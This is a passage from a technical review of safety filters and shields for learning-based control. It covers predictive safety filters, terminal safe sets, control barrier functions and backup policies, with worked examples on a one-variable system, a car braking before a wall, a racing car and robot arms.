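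The dynamics were unknown at first, so the run used the version of the filter that tightens the constraints to allow for model error. The filter began with a little data from around the hanging position and updated its model after each episode of 70 steps. The horizon was N = 20, or one second.

After eight episodes, about 30 seconds of motion, the pendulum reached the upright position without ever violating a constraint. The filter intervened less as the model improved. The same learned policy violated the constraints when run without the filter.

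In the later journal version, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, kept the algorithm and the terminal safe set but replaced the run with a different one:

| | First version | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Angle limits | −60° to 185° | −90° to 190° |
| Largest torque | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Time step | 0.05 s | 0.02 s |
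| Horizon | 20 steps (1 s) | 50 steps (1 s) |
| Learning episodes | 8 | 120 |

In the journal version, a filter that started from 10 data points allowed only cautious movements. After Wabersich and Zeilinger gave it the 18,000 data points from those episodes, it permitted a complete swing-up. The eight episodes in the first version total only 560 steps, so the two runs suggest different amounts of data are needed before the filter stops interfering. They are hard to compare because the models, limits and learning methods differ, and nobody tested whether fewer than 18,000 points would have been enough.

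The paper calls the later pendulum run safe but does not state that it had no violations. The claim that the pendulum had no violations therefore rests on eight simulated episodes. The filter in the later run had a target safety probability of 95%, so an occasional violation would not have contradicted the theory.

Wabersich and Zeilinger do make the claim for a second simulation in the journal version, in which a quadrotor learned to approach a landing point 0.2 metres above the ground. It had to stay above 0.175 metres and keep its vertical speed below 1 metre per second. Without the filter, it touched the ground many times in 240 learning episodes. With the filter and N = 20, it met the constraints in all 240, and the final policy never triggered an intervention. They had encouraged the policy to avoid interventions by adding a heavy penalty for them to the learning objective.

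The quadrotor's terminal safe set was all states at an altitude of at least 1.5 metres, from which a gently tuned controller could keep it safe forever. If that controller flies to the same landing point, the quadrotor soon drops below 1.5 metres, so this set is not invariant either.

### What the search costs

MPS evaluates the backup policy and the model once for each simulated step, whereas the filter has to solve an optimisation problem in which every action of the plan is unknown. In the journal version, Wabersich and Zeilinger acknowledge that the filter's larger safe set requires this extra computation, and they point to fast solvers. They solved the pendulum problem in real time with IPOPT, a general-purpose program for nonlinear optimisation.

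For linear systems the problem is usually *convex*, meaning that the average of any two valid plans is also valid. A solver can then improve a plan little by little until no better one exists, and it can reliably determine whether a valid plan exists. Nonlinear dynamics or obstacles remove this property. For example, a drone can pass a tree on the left or on the right, but the average of the two routes goes through the trunk.

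Solvers for such problems start from a guess and improve it locally. If the guess passes the tree on the left and the gap there is too narrow, the solver may report failure even though the path on the right is clear. It may also return a valid plan whose first action is further from the proposed one than necessary, but this only makes the filter more conservative. Failing to find a plan is more serious, because the recursive feasibility proof shows that a plan exists, not that the solver will find it.

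If the solver fails to find a new plan, the filter applies the next action of the last valid plan, which it has stored. If the solver still has not found a new plan when the stored one runs out, the system is in the terminal safe set and the terminal controller takes over. Wabersich and Zeilinger describe the old trajectory as the route to the terminal safe set whenever the solver cannot find a new plan. Safety therefore requires the solver to succeed only once, on the first plan. Later failures reduce performance, because the system does not follow the learned policy while it executes the stored plan.

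The stored plan is also a good first guess for the solver. If the terminal safe set is invariant, removing the plan's first action and appending the terminal controller's action gives a guess that already meets all the constraints.

Both uses assume an exact model. A stored plan is a fixed list of actions that the filter computed for predicted states, so it does not adjust when the real system drifts from those states. The MPS backup policy does adjust, because it computes each action from the latest measured state. Filters for uncertain models tighten the constraints along the plan to leave room for drift.

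### Recovering from an infeasible state

A gust of wind can push the system to a state from which no plan meets the constraints. MPS rejects every proposal in that state but can still apply a backup action. The filter's optimisation problem has no solution there, so the filter returns no action. A stored plan is of little use because it starts from a state that the system did not reach.

A common repair is to soften the constraints. If the safety constraint is c(x) ≤ 0, a positive value of c measures how badly a state violates it. The softened constraint is c(x_i) ≤ ξ_i, where the *slack* ξ_i is at least 0. A first optimisation finds the smallest total slack that makes a plan possible. A second keeps those slacks fixed and finds the plan whose first action is closest to the proposal. From a feasible state, all the slacks are zero and the filter behaves as before.

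Wabersich and Zeilinger observe that this repair always produces an action but may never bring the system back to the feasible set. Suppose the constraint is a lane edge, and the best plan puts a car 0.1 metres over the edge two steps from now. One step later, the violation in that plan is one step ahead, and the total slack is still 0.1. Because nothing requires the total to fall, the solver may now switch to another plan with a total of 0.1 that again puts the violation two steps ahead.

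The *predictive control barrier function* makes the total slack fall through two changes. The first makes the constraint stricter the further ahead it applies, using c(x_i) ≤ −Δ_i + ξ_i, where Δ₀ = 0 and Δ_i increases with i. Suppose Δ₁ is 0.1 and Δ₂ is 0.2. The violation of 0.1 metres two steps ahead then requires a slack of 0.3. One step later, the same predicted state is only one step ahead, so its constraint is looser and it requires a slack of only 0.2. The solver can switch to another plan only if that plan's total slack is no higher than the existing plan's.

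The second change lets the plan end outside the terminal safe set. The designer must supply a *control barrier function* h_f, which is 0 or less inside the terminal safe set and positive outside. From every state in some region around the set, an available action lowers h_f, and from every state inside the set, an available action keeps it at 0 or below. Extending the plan by one action that lowers h_f therefore reduces the slack ξ_N at its end.

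The full problem is to find

h_PB(x) = the minimum of α_f ξ_N + ‖ξ₀‖ + … + ‖ξ_{N−1}‖,

where α_f is a weight that the designer chooses. The limits on the actions stay hard, since they are physical. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, if α_f is large enough, h_PB is itself a control barrier function, with a larger region than h_f. Two guarantees follow for an exact model:

- Once h_PB is zero it stays zero, and the system violates no constraint from then on.
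- From any state where h_PB is at most α_f γ_f, the system converges to the states where h_PB is zero. The number γ_f is a level of h_f up to which the designer's own function is sure to work.

A larger α_f enlarges the region from which the system recovers, so Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest raising it as far as the solver's numerical accuracy allows.

The guarantee sets no deadline for recovery, but the initial value of h_PB is an upper bound on every later violation, because h_PB falls at every step and is never smaller than the violation at the current state. A second gust can raise h_PB again, and if the gust pushes the system out of the recovery region, the guarantee no longer applies.

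In normal operation, the stricter constraints also make the new filter alter some actions that the original would have accepted, because the states where h_PB is zero form a smaller set than the original filter's feasible set. The new filter solves two optimisation problems per step instead of one, but the slack problem depends only on the current state, so a computer can solve it while the learned policy computes its proposed action.

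Softening suits constraints that a system can break and then meet again, such as a lane edge. It cannot help the car at (7, 6). Even if that car could pass through the wall, it cannot reverse, so no action would then reduce the violation. Wabersich and Zeilinger demonstrated recovery in simulations of a linear system with two state variables and a nonlinear vehicle model.

### The racing filter

Tearle and colleagues tested a predictive safety filter on a 1:28-scale remote-controlled car on a track 0.80 metres wide. They believed this was the first experiment with such a filter on a complex, fast-moving nonlinear system. The filter had to keep the car's two front corners inside the track.

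The car's state had six numbers: its two position coordinates, heading, forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. The actions were the steering angle and a command that drives or brakes the car. The model included the nonlinear forces on the tyres, which matter when a car corners near its limits. A motion capture system measured the car's position and heading.

The filter ran 80 times a second with a horizon of N = 60 steps, or 0.75 seconds, so it had 12.5 milliseconds to choose 120 numbers. Tearle and colleagues used acados, a solver for fast control problems, in a mode that improves the plan a little at each time step instead of solving each problem fully.

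At the edge of what is safe, the plain filter can switch rapidly between the proposed action and its own. They therefore added one term to the objective, a penalty on changes in the actions along the plan. They gave this penalty far less weight than the distance to the proposed action, so that safe proposals would still pass almost unaltered.

The terminal safe set contained states close to steady driving along the centre line at a fixed speed. The plan therefore had to bring the car back near the centre line within 0.75 seconds, but did not have to stop it. Tearle and colleagues computed the set in advance from linearised versions of the model. Either a longer horizon or a larger set could make the filter less restrictive, and they enlarged the set because the computer limited the horizon.

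In the first experiment, a person drove a lap with a joystick. While the driver was careful, the filter's commands closely matched the driver's. The driver then deliberately failed to turn at corners and swerved towards the wall. The filter changed both steering and throttle, and the car stayed on the track throughout the lap.

In the second experiment, a neural network with three hidden layers of 64 units learned to race by imitating an expert controller. In the training method, DAgger, the network drives, the expert labels the states the network visits with the correct actions, and the network is retrained on the growing data set. Because a partly trained network makes mistakes, the filter protected the car while the network drove and while the car came to a stop for retraining. In the first episode, the network tried to cut corners and the filter intervened many times. In a later episode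 (the fifth according to the text, the fourth according to the figure), the filter made almost no major interventions, and the car followed a line close to the expert's.

The experiments show that a filter of this kind can run fast enough for an aggressive driver on real hardware, but they do not test the guarantee. Tearle and colleagues plotted one human lap and two training episodes, and reported neither solve times nor a comparison with another shield. They softened both the track limits and the terminal constraint so that the solver would always have a valid plan, which means the filter could in principle have let the car leave the track.

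The terminal safe set also does not meet the proof's requirements. It is invariant on a stretch of track with constant curvature, but the steady motion at its centre changes abruptly where stretches of different curvature join. Tearle and colleagues acknowledge that invariance does not strictly hold at these joins. In practice the controller handled the jumps, and they judged the set adequate.

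## Where terminal safe sets come from

Both kinds of shield need a terminal safe set before they can run, and their proofs hold only if the set is correct. For some machines a designer can write one by hand, while for others computing the best available set takes more memory than most computers have. A larger set can be worth computing because a fallback plan reaches it sooner, so the shield blocks fewer safe actions.

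A system with one state variable is enough to compare most of the methods. Its dynamics are x′ = 1.2x + u, where the action u is between −1 and 1, and a state is safe if x is between −10 and 10. Without any action, x grows by 20% per step. At a positive x, the strongest correction is u = −1, which gives 1.2x − 1. This is less than x only if x is below 5. Starting from 5.5, x grows whatever the controller does, and it passes 10 after 13 steps at the latest. The viability kernel therefore runs from −5 to 5, and half of the safe range lies outside it.

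### Resting points

The simplest terminal safe set consists of resting points. It is invariant for both linear and nonlinear systems, and finding the points only requires solving x = f(x, u).

However, the set is usually small. For a machine that moves, it contains only resting points, where speed is zero, so every fallback plan must bring the machine to a complete stop within the horizon. Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues (2023), in *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set*, warn that this requirement can drastically reduce the number of states from which a predictive controller finds a plan.

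The one-variable system is an exception. The action u = −0.2x holds any state up to 5 in place, so its resting points fill the whole kernel. But this action doesn't correct errors. If a small error moves the state from 5 to 5.01, no controller can keep the system safe, and small errors can also make smaller states drift towards the edge. A more robust terminal safe set has a controller that pulls the state back towards the middle.

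### Regions around a resting point

The usual way to build such a region starts with a linear approximation of the dynamics near the resting point. Bastani applies the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) to this approximation. The LQR is the feedback u = Kx that minimises the sum of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over all future steps, where x is the deviation from the resting point and the matrices Q and R weight deviations and control effort. The calculation also gives the minimum value of this sum from each starting state, which has the form V(x) = xᵀPx.

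Under the feedback, this cost V(x) falls at every step of the linear model. The set of states with V(x) ≤ ε, called a *sublevel set* of V, is an ellipsoid around the resting point. A system that starts inside cannot leave, because V would have to rise. The argument works for any function V and any controller, as long as V does not rise from any state in the set.

In the one-variable system, the feedback u = −0.7x gives x′ = 0.5x, so V(x) = x² falls at every step. The feedback respects the action limit as long as 0.7x is at most 1 in size, which means up to x = 1.43. The region from −1.43 to 1.43 is therefore a valid terminal safe set. Other feedbacks give other sizes:

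| Feedback | Next state | Largest x within the action limit |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2x | 0 | 0.83 |
| −0.7x | 0.5x | 1.43 |
| −0.3x | 0.9x | 3.33 |
| −0.2x | x | 5 |

Feedback with a smaller coefficient is valid over a larger region but corrects errors more slowly. With LQR, the designer sets this tradeoff through Q and R. Bastani allows any positive definite matrices and gives the identity as an example, which here leads to u = −0.79x and a region up to 1.26. Even making R very large relative to Q only lowers the coefficient to 0.37, so no LQR feedback gives a region larger than 2.73.

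### Certification by sums of squares

For a nonlinear system, the linear approximation becomes less accurate away from the resting point, and V may start to rise. The designer needs the largest ε for which the sublevel set is still invariant and contains only safe states. Bastani assumes that the safe states form a region with flat sides, Ax ≤ b, and writes f(x) for the next state under the feedback. He then looks for the largest ε that satisfies two constraints for every x:

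- V(x) − V(f(x)) + λ(x)(V(x) − ε) ≥ 0
- b − Ax + μ(x)(V(x) − ε) ≥ 0

The optimisation also chooses the multipliers λ and μ, which must never be negative.

Inside the sublevel set, V(x) − ε is zero or negative, so the term with λ cannot help satisfy the first constraint. V(x) − V(f(x)) must therefore be at least 0, which means that V does not increase. Outside the set, the term with λ is positive, and a large enough λ can satisfy the constraint whatever the system does. The constraint with μ works the same way and forces every state in the set to satisfy Ax ≤ b.

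A computer cannot test these inequalities at infinitely many states one by one. If the dynamics are polynomial, it can search for a way to write each left-hand side as a sum of squares of polynomials, which is never negative. *Semidefinite programming*, a form of convex optimisation, can do this search for a fixed ε, and the designer adjusts ε to find the largest value for which it succeeds. Some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares, so the resulting set may be smaller than necessary, but it still satisfies the inequalities.

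In the one-variable system with u = −0.7x, the first constraint holds with λ = 0, because V(x) − V(f(x)) is 0.75x². For the upper limit of 10, μ = 1/20 and ε = 100 turn the second constraint into

10 − x + (x² − 100)/20 = (x − 10)²/20,

which is a square. The lower limit works in the same way, so the program certifies the whole range from −10 to 10. This result is wrong for the real system, whose kernel ends at 5. Neither constraint includes the action limit, and at x = 10 the feedback would require u = −7. A machine with limited motors needs another constraint of the same form:

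1 − 0.7x + ν(x² − ε) ≥ 0.

With ν = 0.245, the largest possible ε is 2.04, and the left-hand side becomes 0.245(x − 1.43)². The certified region shrinks to the correct one, up to 1.43.

The certificate is a proof if the dynamics are polynomial, but only strong evidence if they are approximated, as in Bastani's cart-pole experiment. The computation grows quickly with the number of state variables, though more slowly than it would with a grid. Bastani's degree-5 approximation makes V(f(x)) a polynomial of degree 10. To write a general polynomial of that degree as a sum of squares, the solver must find a matrix with 126 rows for four variables and 6,188 rows for twelve.

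Symmetry can save much of this work. The cart-pole behaves the same wherever the cart is, so Bastani computed the region once, for a cart at the origin, and shifted it to every other position.

### Invariant polytopes for linear systems

If the system is linear and its limits have flat sides, the designer can find the largest invariant set for a given feedback exactly. The designer starts with all states that satisfy the limits on states and actions, then removes those that would violate them one step later, two steps later, and so on, until a further step removes nothing. Each step adds flat sides, so the result is a *polytope*, a region bounded by flat sides, which can extend into corners that an ellipsoid inside the same limits would leave out.

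This is the elimination method that produces the viability kernel, but with a fixed controller and with inequalities in place of individual states. For the one-variable system with u = −0.7x, the method stops after one round at ±1.43. In larger systems, the number of sides can become the main computational burden. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses implicit descriptions of the sets for linear systems under convex constraints.

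The largest invariant set for one feedback may still be much smaller than the kernel. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) gives an example with two state variables, in which a predictive controller uses such a set, computed for an LQR feedback, as its terminal set. A small neural network was trained on 62,500 samples to imitate that controller. The paper proves that the network brings the system to rest even from some states for which the original controller has no valid plan.

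### A convex approximation for the racing car

Tearle and colleagues used a miniature racing car whose tyre forces are nonlinear, so a single linear model does not describe it well. They first expressed the car's motion relative to the track, using its sideways distance from the centre line, angle to the track, forward and sideways speeds, and rate of turn. In these coordinates, a car driving steadily around a bend of constant curvature is at an equilibrium, even though it is moving. They note that these equilibria alone would form an invariant terminal set, but a rather restrictive one.

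To enlarge the terminal safe set, Tearle and colleagues chose 21 evenly spaced curvatures from −2.5 to 2.5 and linearised the model at the equilibrium for each. They then used a semidefinite program to find one feedback gain K and one ellipsoid, xᵀPx ≤ 1, that worked for all 21. Every state in the ellipsoid had to satisfy the track and action limits, and xᵀPx had to fall by a prescribed amount at each step to allow for linearisation error. The problem is not convex in K and P because they are multiplied together, so Tearle and colleagues replaced them with E = P⁻¹ and Y = KE. This made the constraints convex, and the solver could then find the ellipsoid of largest volume.

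This program guarantees invariance only for the linear models at the 21 curvatures. Tearle and colleagues therefore searched for a counterexample in the nonlinear model, at any curvature in the range, by maximising xᵀPx at the next state from anywhere in the ellipsoid. A result above 1 would have meant that the car could leave the ellipsoid, and they would have had to shrink it. They ran the search from 1,000 random starting points and never got a result above 1.

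These runs are not a proof. The problem is not convex, so each run may have stopped at a local maximum and missed a worse state.

### Computing the kernel on a grid

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is a method for computing the viability kernel itself. It gives each state a value, which is the smallest safety margin the system will ever have if the controller acts as well as possible. Wherever this value is positive, the controller can avoid failure. In the one-variable system, the margin is 10 − |x|. At x = 4, the value is 6 because the controller can keep x from growing. At x = 5.5, the current margin is 4.5, but it becomes negative within 13 steps, so the value is negative if the computation covers at least 13 steps.

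Hamilton-Jacobi reachability handles nonlinear dynamics and bounded disturbances, treating the disturbances as an opponent's moves. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) traces it to the theory of differential games. The method's value function also gives the best action in each state, so the designer does not need a separate backup policy.

The standard computation stores the value at every point of a grid. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) estimates that storing one number per point on a six-dimensional grid with 101 points per axis takes several terabytes. A robot arm with only three joints already has six dimensions, because each joint has a position and a speed. The computer must also compare actions at each point, and three motors with 11 settings each give 1,331 combinations. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional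 Reachability* (2022) calls grid methods practically intractable beyond five dimensions, a slightly higher limit than Wabersich and Zeilinger's.

That paper builds on DeepReach, which replaces the grid with a neural network. This removes the memory problem, but the network only approximates the values, so a positive value no longer proves that a state is safe.

Another approach keeps the proof by enclosing the kernel between an inner and an outer approximation. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) does this for systems modeled by known physics plus a neural network correction. The method bounds the dynamics with intervals, which reduces the infinitely many possible actions to a finite number of representative cases, and then computes both approximations. A designer can use the inner one as a terminal safe set, and the gap between the two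 shows how much larger a better computation could make it.

### How the fallback enlarges a small set

The one-variable system shows how much the backup policy adds to a small terminal safe set. Suppose that set is the certified region up to 1.43. The backup policy uses u = −0.7x inside the set and applies the strongest correction outside it.

For a positive x outside the region, the backup action is −1, and the distance from the next state to 5 is 5 − (1.2x − 1) = 1.2(5 − x). The distance from the edge of the kernel therefore grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. The system is in the terminal safe set once that distance is at least 5 − 1.43 = 3.57. It can get there in k steps from any state up to

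5 − 3.57/1.2ᵏ.

| Steps of fallback k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest recoverable x | 1.43 | 2.02 | 2.52 | 3.56 | 4.42 | 4.91 |
| Share of the kernel | 29% | 40% | 50% | 71% | 88% | 98% |

The designer has to certify only 29% of the kernel in advance, and ten steps of simulation raise coverage to 88%. Each additional step adds less, and the last few per cent take as many steps as all the rest.

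If there isn't enough computing time for a longer horizon, the shield can add states it has already verified to its terminal safe set. In *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026), the filter stores small balls of certified states while the system runs and adds them to the set. In the one-variable system, a five-step shield that had stored every state up to 3.56 could use those states as its new terminal safe set. Five more steps would then reach 4.42, the same as a ten-step horizon. The safety proof still holds because the filter certifies each ball before adding it.

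*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) describes a looser version. The filter stores states from which it found a good plan, discards outliers, and uses either the smallest convex region around the rest or an ellipsoid fitted to them as the terminal set. Filling in the space between safe states is justified for a linear system with convex constraints, but in a nonlinear system a state between two safe ones may be unsafe. The set is a heuristic, and the proof of recursive feasibility does not apply to it.

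### Learned sets and N-step invariance

Machine learning can approximate the kernel for systems too large for a grid. *VBOC* (2023) does this for robot arms by solving optimal control problems whose solutions lie exactly on the boundary of the kernel. The boundary has one dimension fewer than the kernel, so the method needs less data than one that explores the whole state space. A neural network then learns the boundary as the highest safe joint speed in each state. The method still scales exponentially with dimension, and the experiments cover joint limits but not obstacles.

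The designer can make the learned set more cautious by reducing the permitted speed by a safety margin. If the margin is large enough, the set lies entirely inside the kernel, but it may still not be control invariant, in which case it no longer guarantees recursive feasibility. For the car in front of the wall, the set containing only (9, 5) and (0, 0) lies inside the kernel, but the car leaves the set while braking from the first state to the second.

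Lunardi and colleagues recover it under a weaker condition. A set is *N-step control invariant* if, from each of its states, the system can return to the set within N steps without leaving the safe states. Ordinary control invariance is the case N = 1. The car's set of two states is 3-step control invariant because the car can reach (0, 0) from (9, 5) in three steps and then stay there.

Their controller uses this property by moving the constraint along the plan. Suppose the plan at one step ends in the learned set, N steps ahead. At the next step, the same predicted state is only N − 1 steps ahead, and the controller requires the new plan to be in the set at that point. This hard constraint comes one step closer each time. A heavily weighted penalty also pushes the end of the plan toward the set. Once the end of the plan lies in the set, the hard constraint can move back there. Lunardi and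 colleagues prove that this always happens in time if the set is N-step control invariant and the penalty is large enough.

They acknowledge that computing such a set exactly is as hard as computing an ordinary control invariant set, but argue that an approximation is more likely to satisfy the weaker condition. They add an emergency procedure in case it does not. When the controller can no longer keep the constraint, it computes a path from the learned set to a resting point and abandons the task. This protects the system if every state in the learned set has such a path and the solver finds it in time.

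Lunardi and colleagues compared several controllers on a simulated arm with three joints. Each made 100 attempts to move the arm close to a joint limit, with a safety margin of either 2% or 10%:

| Controller | Completed | Aborted safely, 2% / 10% | Violated a limit, 2% / 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No terminal constraint | 69 | – | 31 / 31 |
| Penalty for ending outside the set | 69 | – | 31 / 31 |
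| Required to end in the set, with abort | 70 | 8 / 21 | 22 / 9 |
| Moving constraint, with abort | 77 | 18 / 20 | 5 / 3 |

The moving constraint led to the fewest violations and the most completed tasks. Three violations occurred even with the larger margin, so at least one assumption failed. The abort procedure also had an unrealistic advantage with this controller. It has to finish within one time step of 5 milliseconds, but it took up to 80 milliseconds, and the simulation paused until it finished.

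La Rocca, Lunardi and colleagues ran a smaller test on a double pendulum with four state variables in *Safe Nonlinear Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set*. The moving constraint completed 95 of 100 tasks and safely aborted the other five. A fixed terminal constraint led to nine violations, which they say probably occurred because the solver failed to find abort paths that existed.

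Other methods learn a function V instead of a boundary and use its sublevel set as the terminal safe set. *Reference-Free Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control with Neural Certificates* (2025) requires only the last state of each plan to lie in this set. The system can therefore pass through unexplored states, and the data collected there improve V. The method checks the conditions on V only at sampled states, so it can miss violations between them. According to *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026), exact verification of such networks is possible but hard to scale to large state spaces and deep networks.

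### Sets estimated from data

All these methods need a model of the dynamics. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) instead estimate a set from recorded transitions. From every state in the set they seek, some policy keeps the system in the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. Because the data are random, this claim holds with a chosen level of confidence.

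The method starts with all safe states. For each one, it works backwards from step N to estimate the highest achievable probability of staying in the set, then subtracts a margin for statistical error. It removes states that fall below 1 − ε and repeats the calculation until the set stops changing. The method selects the final set because it looks safe in these data, so Hashimoto and colleagues test it on fresh data before the shield may use it.

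This result is weaker than invariance because it covers a limited time and allows failures. If a shield guarantees only that the next state stays in the set with probability 99%, the probability of staying for 100 steps could be as low as 37%. The method also requires a small initial safe set, finitely many actions, and transition probabilities that are weighted sums of known functions. Continuous states need a grid, so the limit on dimensions applies here too.

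Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield on a version of MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The state has only two variables, and the grid had 6,000 points. With each of two learning algorithms, the shield raised the number of training runs without violations from 9 of 30 to all 30. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 for one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 for the other. The researchers set the statistical margin with a tuning parameter instead of deriving it from the theoretical confidence level, so the theorem does not guarantee the lack of violations they observed.

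### Starting without a safe set

*Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (Pflueger and Everett, 2025) uses no terminal safe set and doesn't even require a description of the safe states. Its method needs only a simulator and a safe starting state. It accepts an action if a planner finds a way back from the next state to the current one.

This reasoning holds only if the system can never leave an unsafe state. In that case, no plan could lead from an unsafe next state back to a safe one. So if a return plan exists, the next state must be safe, and the same argument applies at every later step.

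The assumption suits a robot that breaks when it falls, but not a car that can steer back after crossing a lane marking. The test also rejects safe actions that cannot be undone. The car in front of the wall has no reverse gear and could not return to its parking place, so the method would keep it parked.

A planner that tries random action sequences can almost never return to exactly the same state, so Pflueger and Everett accept a plan that comes within a tolerance δ of the current state. With this tolerance, the safety proof no longer holds. In the one-variable system at x = 4.95 with δ = 0.15, the action −0.88 leads to 5.06, which is within the tolerance, so the method accepts it. But 5.06 lies outside the kernel, and no later action can keep the system safe. The method keeps accepting the strongest correction until x exceeds 5.75, because each step up to that point is smaller than δ.

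No such failure occurred in the experiments. In 300,000 short simulated drives among obstacles, the method's result differed from the true safety check 264,064 times at δ = 0.075 and 27,974 times at δ = 0.15. In every case, the method rejected a safe action. On a cart-pole task, a learner with this shield had no violations during training, while an unshielded learner violated the limits in 77% of episodes. The shielded learner's final reward was 534, compared with 538 for a learner whose shield was given the true constraints.

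### Whether a backup policy is easier to find than a large safe set

Schoellig and colleagues say predictive safety filters have the advantage of needing only a local invariant set rather than a large one. Lunardi and colleagues object that, in model predictive shielding, finding a working backup policy and its small set is about as complex as finding a large safe set.

The one-variable system partly supports the objection. The fallback reached 88% of the kernel in ten steps because the backup policy used the full correction. If it used only half, with u = −0.5 for positive x, the next state would be smaller than x only when x is below 2.5, and states above 2.5 would be unrecoverable over any horizon. The backup policy must act almost perfectly near the edge of the kernel to recover from states there, and finding such a policy is roughly equivalent to finding the kernel.

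Both sets are easy to find in this example, so it cannot show that the small set is easier. A designer who chose u = −0.2x would certify the whole kernel at once. The small set becomes easier to find than the kernel in higher dimensions. For a system with six state variables, the quadratic function has 21 coefficients, whereas the grid has a trillion points.

The two approaches also fail differently. The sum-of-squares program without the action limit produced a large set that extended to 10, and a shield that relied on it would let the system reach 7, from which it cannot recover. A backup policy with half the correction is also a poor design, but it only makes the shield more restrictive. The objection is therefore sound for a designer who wants to refuse as few safe actions as possible, but a correct small set and a mediocre backup policy are enough for safety alone.

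## Where backup policies come from

A backup policy has to bring the system to the terminal safe set and then keep it there. These two jobs need different evidence, so designers often build a separate controller for each.

### The recovery part and the invariance part

Bastani builds the backup policy from a *recovery policy*, which is meant to drive the system into the terminal safe set, and an *equilibrium policy*, which holds it there. For example, the recovery policy slows a running robot to a standstill, and the equilibrium policy keeps it upright from then on.

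Only the equilibrium policy needs a proof in advance, because it must work for unlimited time and no simulation can run that long. Recovery takes fewer than N steps, so the shield can simulate all of it. The recovery policy can therefore be a neural network that nobody has analysed, provided the model is exact and the policy is deterministic. If the model is inexact, the real system passes through slightly different states, where the network may act differently than it did in simulation.

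Filters that use *backup control barrier functions* rely on the same division. They simulate the backup policy from the current state and calculate how each possible action would change the safety margin along the simulated path. They then apply the action closest to the proposed one that does not reduce this margin too fast. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) gives the underlying theorem that the states from which the backup policy safely reaches a control invariant set within a fixed time also form a control invariant set.

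*Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that the controller that brings the system to the original set may not be able to keep it there. Its combined policy uses the invariance controller throughout the set and changes smoothly to the recovery controller outside. The change must be smooth because the filter differentiates the simulated path. MPS uses the path without differentiating it, so it can switch controllers abruptly.

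### How the backup policy limits the shield

Suppose the car is 20 metres from the wall at speed 5 and the learned policy proposes to accelerate by 1. The next state is (15, 6). The shield's verdict depends on how hard its backup policy brakes:

| Braking per step | Simulated path from (15, 6) | Metres needed to stop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (9, 4), (5, 2), (3, 0) | 12 | accept |
| 1 | (9, 5), (4, 4), (0, 3), (−3, 2) | 21 | refuse |

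The car and its brakes are the same in both cases. With the gentle backup, the shield rejects a safe action because that backup never brakes fully.

On the grid of distances up to 12 and speeds up to 6, gentle braking recovers only 45 of the 57 states in the viability kernel, and none with a speed above 4. A longer horizon cannot add the other 12, because the car eventually hits the wall from those states under gentle braking. *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints* (2023) reports the same limit for an inverted pendulum, whose recoverable set was already as large as the chosen backup policy allowed.

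Gentle braking also takes more computation. A car at speed 6 needs six steps to stop instead of three, so the shield must check seven states instead of four. A designer may still prefer gentle braking for the passengers' comfort. MPS applies the backup policy's action whenever it rejects a proposed action, so a shield with a gentle backup policy intervenes less abruptly, though earlier.

An overly aggressive backup policy can also shrink the recoverable set, as Kim and colleagues warn in their comparison of backup-based filters. For example, a car that brakes as hard as it can in a bend may skid off the road.

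### Hand-written manoeuvres

For many machines, a designer can write the recovery policy by hand. Bastani suggests that a car could brake hard. A quadcopter can slow down and hover. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, but it can fly to a holding circle and loiter there. Its terminal safe set then contains states of steady circling instead of resting points, and the whole circle must be clear of obstacles.

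Stopping on the spot is unsafe if the machine blocks the way. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a hallway where traffic took up the full width. Their backup policy drove the robot to a pocket in the side wall and kept it there, or kept it near the goal if it had already arrived. The pocket and the goal area together formed the terminal safe set. In their highway simulation, the backup policy moved the car to a designated lane.

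Both policies are proportional-derivative (PD) controllers, which push harder the further the machine is from its target and damp its motion as it approaches. Such a controller is quick to write and simulate, but the designer has to know in advance where the refuge is.

### Linear feedback

Goodall and Belardinelli use a linear-quadratic regulator that steers towards a resting point, and they compute a region around that point that is invariant under the regulator. The same linear feedback serves as the recovery policy outside the region.

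For the one-variable system x′ = 1.2x + u, the feedback u = −0.7x, capped at the largest permitted action, is the best possible recovery policy. In systems with more variables, a feedback capped this way can fail far from the resting point.

A designer can also optimise the recovery in advance. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) computes a larger set around the original terminal safe set, together with an extended controller that keeps the system in the larger set. The filter then uses the larger set as its terminal safe set, so its simulated path has a bigger target.

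### Training a recovery policy

If no suitable manoeuvre is obvious, reinforcement learning can produce one. Bastani trains the recovery policy on states that the learned policy reaches, choosing each start state as follows:

1. Draw a state from those in which the task can begin.
2. Draw a number of steps t from 0 to N, with every number equally likely.
3. Run the learned policy for t steps.
4. If the resulting state is safe, start a training run there. Otherwise, discard it and draw again.

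The recovery policy is trained on the kinds of states from which the shield may have to use it. A robot already running under the learned policy is much harder to stop than one that has just started moving.

Bastani offers two losses, which training minimises in total over a run. One is −1 for every step in the terminal safe set and 0 for every other step. The other is the squared distance to the nearest safe resting point. For the car, this point has the same position and speed 0, so the squared distance is v². Over ten states starting at speed 6, with plenty of road ahead, the totals are:

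| Braking per step | Terminal-set loss | Squared-distance loss |
|---|---|---|
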